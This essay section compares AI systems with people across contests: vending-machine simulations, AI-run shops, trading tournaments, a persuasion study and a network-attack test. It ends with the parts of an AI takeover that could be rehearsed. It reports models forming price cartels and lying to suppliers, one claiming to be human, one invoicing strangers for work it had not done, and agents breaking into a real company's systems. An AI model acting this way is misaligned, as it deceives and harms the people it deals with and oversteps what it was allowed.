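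Those scores are much closer than the ones between people and the best chess engines. Under the Elo formula, 189–67 corresponds to a lead of about 180 points and 32–18 to a lead of about 100, whereas Stockfish is about 800 points ahead of Carlsen. Luck may explain some of the difference, since a player who cannot see the enemy has to guess where to look. The program had also trained for only seven days on four graphics processors, and more training might have increased its lead. Still, the best person wins about a quarter to a third of the time in this game against a program described as "superhuman".

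### A year with a simulated vending machine

A business has no fixed list of moves, and its owner may wait weeks to find out whether a decision was good. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested whether language models could run a simulated vending machine for a long time without losing track of what they were doing. Each task, such as ordering stock or setting a price, was simple. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model failed badly in some. A model might misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, then go into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These failures did not coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a larger memory would probably not have prevented them.

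Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since released a harder version of the test, *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It has to find suppliers, haggle with them, stock the machine and pay a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

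Scores have risen quickly. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), xAI's Grok 4.3 finished with $35 on average, and Grok 4.7 with $10,537. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September with $15,515, followed by the much cheaper GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Meltdowns like those of 2025 are now rare enough among the leading models that even their averages show a large profit.

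AI systems still score well below what seems possible. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's balance. Nobody appears to have tested that estimate by having people play. If the best score keeps rising by $822 a month, its average so far, AI will take almost five more years to reach $63,000, though a linear projection is unreliable over so long a period.

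In a harder simulation, nearly all models also did worse than a fixed set of rules with no AI in it. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes CEO-Bench, in which researchers at Princeton University gave models a fictional software company with $1 million and no customers. A model had to set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large clients for 500 simulated days. It had to infer how satisfied customers were from complaints and cancellations. Most models went bankrupt. Barak and Edelman would expect a rule of thumb to do well in such a long contest. But the result is weak evidence about how much skill can achieve, because three models made money and a better planner might make far more.

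### When the vending machines compete

Andon Labs also runs an Arena, where several models run vending machines at the same location. The models can undercut one another, trade, or email each other to propose deals. Three rounds in 2026 can be compared with the same models' solo results. The April result comes from Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), which relies on a post by Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5. The July balances come from TechFeed.

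| Round | Average balance alone | Result in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.7 $10,937; GPT-5.5 $7,524 | GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 $11,182; GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619 | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400; Opus 5 about $7,000 |
| September | GPT-6 Sol $14,428; Grok 4.7 $10,537; Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235 | GPT-6 Sol $10,530; Opus 5.5 $8,094; Grok 4.7 $7,930 |

All the models with known balances made less money when they had rivals. GPT-6 Sol's balance, for example, was 27 per cent lower, much as the traders in the earlier example earned less once others had made the same discovery. In April and July, the model that earned more when running alone came second to the other. The July result may be chance, since the two balances were close and Opus 5's solo results varied a lot from run to run. The April result is harder to explain by chance, because Opus 4.7 had been $3,400 ahead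 when the models ran alone. In September, the model with the best solo result also won against rivals, taking three of the four games. A high solo score is therefore some guide to which model will win against rivals, but not a reliable one.

Older models failed mostly because they were gullible. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that GPT-5.1 paid a supplier that turned out to have gone out of business, and bought cans of soda for $2.40 each. Newer models are more likely to cheat. Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and sent its competitors to expensive suppliers. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 rejected collusion about thirty times but lied to suppliers. In one case, it told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for a soda when it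 was paying $1.35, and got the lower price.

Lying can evidently help a model score higher, but GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. In the Arena, Opus 5 formed cartels but still finished behind GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Most of the difference between models must therefore come from ordinary skills, such as finding a cheap supplier and working steadily until the last day of the year.

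### Real shops with real customers

Results have been much worse with real money. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude, which they called Claudius, in charge of a vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) says that Claudius at first lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let the staff talk it into steep discounts. In December 2025, Anthropic tried a similar machine in the offices of the Wall Street Journal, with a second AI as chief executive. According to Futurism, the two AIs started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

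The customers in these offices were unusually difficult. Many enjoyed seeing what they could get the machine to do, and they could keep trying until something worked, like the researchers who attacked KataGo. The AI could not practise against these customers beforehand.

Andon Labs then opened a shop in San Francisco. Its founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent called Luna, which also runs on Claude, $100,000 to build a profitable business. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that after four months the shop was down $62,000. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. One of the shop's three employees said she had to "boss the boss" and that Luna forgot things.

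Rent alone would have come to $30,000 over those four months, nearly half of the loss, and many new shops lose money at first. There was no similar shop with a human manager for comparison. The missed opening days are better evidence of bad management than the loss, because a competent manager would have arranged cover.

Two other tests let AI agents choose their own business. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven leading models a computer, $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Together they earned nothing and spent about $360, plus about $2,800 in fees for running the models. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 sent unwanted emails to job seekers, and Meta's Muse was inactive for over 40 hours in a row. Most people would also struggle to start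 a profitable business in three days.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent a business and try to sell to the public. The fifteen businesses on its leaderboard, which include a printer of funeral programmes and a translation service, had made 12 sales between them and lost $2,742. Each had lost money, so an agent that did nothing would have beaten them all. Exhibit Volume had the smallest loss, $18, and had made no sales.

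Models from the same companies make thousands of dollars in a simulated year but lose money in real businesses. Part of the reason may be that a simulation always has customers who want the product. A real business has to find them, and nobody had told the models in advance that there were any.

### Six weeks in the markets

Success is easier to measure in trading than in shopkeeping, and the competition is much stronger. AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, but that doesn't guarantee a profit, because market prices already reflect what other traders expect.

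The best-known contest is Alpha Arena. The research company Nof1 ran it to find out whether a language model could trade with little guidance and no special training, according to its *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. Six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrencies in October 2025, and the first season ended about two and a half weeks later, on 3 November. The table uses the final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

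| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Leaving the money alone, the simplest benchmark, would have returned zero and come third. The six models together lost 30 per cent.

Qwen could have won by luck. The six returns have a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points. If luck had produced all of that spread, the best of six traders would typically finish about 44 points above the average, and Qwen finished 52 points above it. The four large losses are more informative, because a trader that loses over 40 per cent in less than three weeks is taking enormous risks, whatever the cause of the loss.

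A contest needs to last much longer to identify a good trader. Suppose a trader's average gain in a year, beyond what cash would earn, equals one standard deviation of the yearly result. Many professional investors would be delighted with that record. The chance that this trader is ahead of cash after *T* years is Φ(√*T*), by the earlier formula for contests of many rounds. That chance is 0.59 after two and a half weeks, 0.63 after six weeks, 0.84 after a year and 0.98 after four years. Alpha Arena could therefore distinguish this excellent trader from one with no skill only slightly better than chance.

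Like Alpha Arena, a second trading contest did not show that any of the models in it can beat a market. HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* had ten models trade currencies for six weeks. Qwen, Kimi and Seed made the most. GPT, which had come last in Alpha Arena, roughly broke even, as did GLM, while DeepSeek, which had come second there, made one of the larger losses. Qwen did well both times, but if luck alone decided the rankings, any given model would have a 30 per cent chance of finishing in the top three of ten. The markets were different and the companies may have entered newer models, so we should not expect identical rankings even from skilled traders.

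### Arguing with strangers

Outside games, AI systems have most clearly beaten human experts at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a British policy proposal. They then discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated their agreement again.

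The AI's opponents were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The table shows how much each group changed people's opinions, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

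| Persuader | Change in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children at the end of each conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6p, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p.

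The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed, and these results do not show that it planned its arguments better. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People would face the same speed advantage in any real conflict conducted by text message.

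Most of the effect had also worn off when the researchers asked the same people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. This fading might not matter to an AI that needed someone to click a link or approve a payment today, but one that needed an ally for years would have to keep talking to that person.

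Nobody was arguing the other side, either. In an election or a power struggle, a voter or official would also hear from opponents, who could have AI of their own. The stakes were tiny for participants, and someone who will give 21p more to a children's charity might still refuse to betray an employer. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that the AI might do less well against friends and colleagues whom people already trust.

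### Breaking into computer networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI systems can attack a simulated company network from start to finish. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would differ by at least this much more than a third of the time by chance.

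Nobody defended the network, so these figures are evidence that the systems can carry out a long plan when nobody is responding to them. A defender who noticed the first step could block the later ones. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Which contests AI systems win

The table puts the main cases side by side.

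| Contest | Length | Score | Hidden information | Active opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | Minutes | Win or loss | Yes | One player | Above 99.8% of ranked players |
| Diplomacy | Hours | Share of points | Others' plans | Six players | Top tenth |
| Generals.io | Minutes | Win or loss | Yes | One player | Beat the two best people |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Simulated year | Final balance | Yes | Suppliers | About a quarter of the estimated human score |
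| Luna's shop | Four months so far | Profit | Yes | Little | Lost $62,000 |
| Alpha Arena | Two and a half weeks | Final balance | Yes | The whole market | Four of six lost heavily |
| Persuasion | 14 minutes | Change in opinion | Listener's views | None | Beat every group of people |
| Simulated network | Many steps | Completed or not | Yes | None | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 |

Nearly every contest has some hidden information, so its presence doesn't explain why AI systems succeeded in some and failed in others. The strength of the opposition doesn't explain it either. AI systems beat determined experts at Generals.io but lost money running a shop where nobody was trying very hard to stop them.

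Waiting a long time to learn whether a decision was right seems to hurt AI systems more than the length of a contest does. The clearest successes took minutes and the clearest failures took weeks or months, but a StarCraft match involves thousands of actions, and the best models now get through thousands of messages in Vending-Bench without their performance collapsing.

The best predictor of success is therefore whether a system or its developers can get a reliable score many times before the contest that counts. The simulator for Generals.io can run more than 40 million frames per second on one processor, so the program could learn from far more games than any person will ever play. A shop produces only one set of accounts a month. Trading produces a score every second, but most of that score is due to luck. Even the persuasion result fits, because the researchers told the AI to use a strategy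 that had worked best in earlier experiments with thousands of people.

This conclusion rests on a small, non-random set of contests. It also combines results from game programs, each trained for a single game, with results from shopkeepers and traders that were general language models relying on what they already knew. A model trained on millions of simulated shops might run a real one well, but if Lee is right about simulation, the company training it would first need a lot of data from real shops. Training also doesn't remove every weakness, as KataGo's losses to the ring trap show.

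No AI could rehearse an entire fight for control of the world, but it could practice many of the parts. For example, a developer can run an attack on a copied network, or a conversation with a volunteer, thousands of times and score each attempt. AI systems could become far better than people at such parts and still have no experience of combining them against opponents who were trying to stop them.
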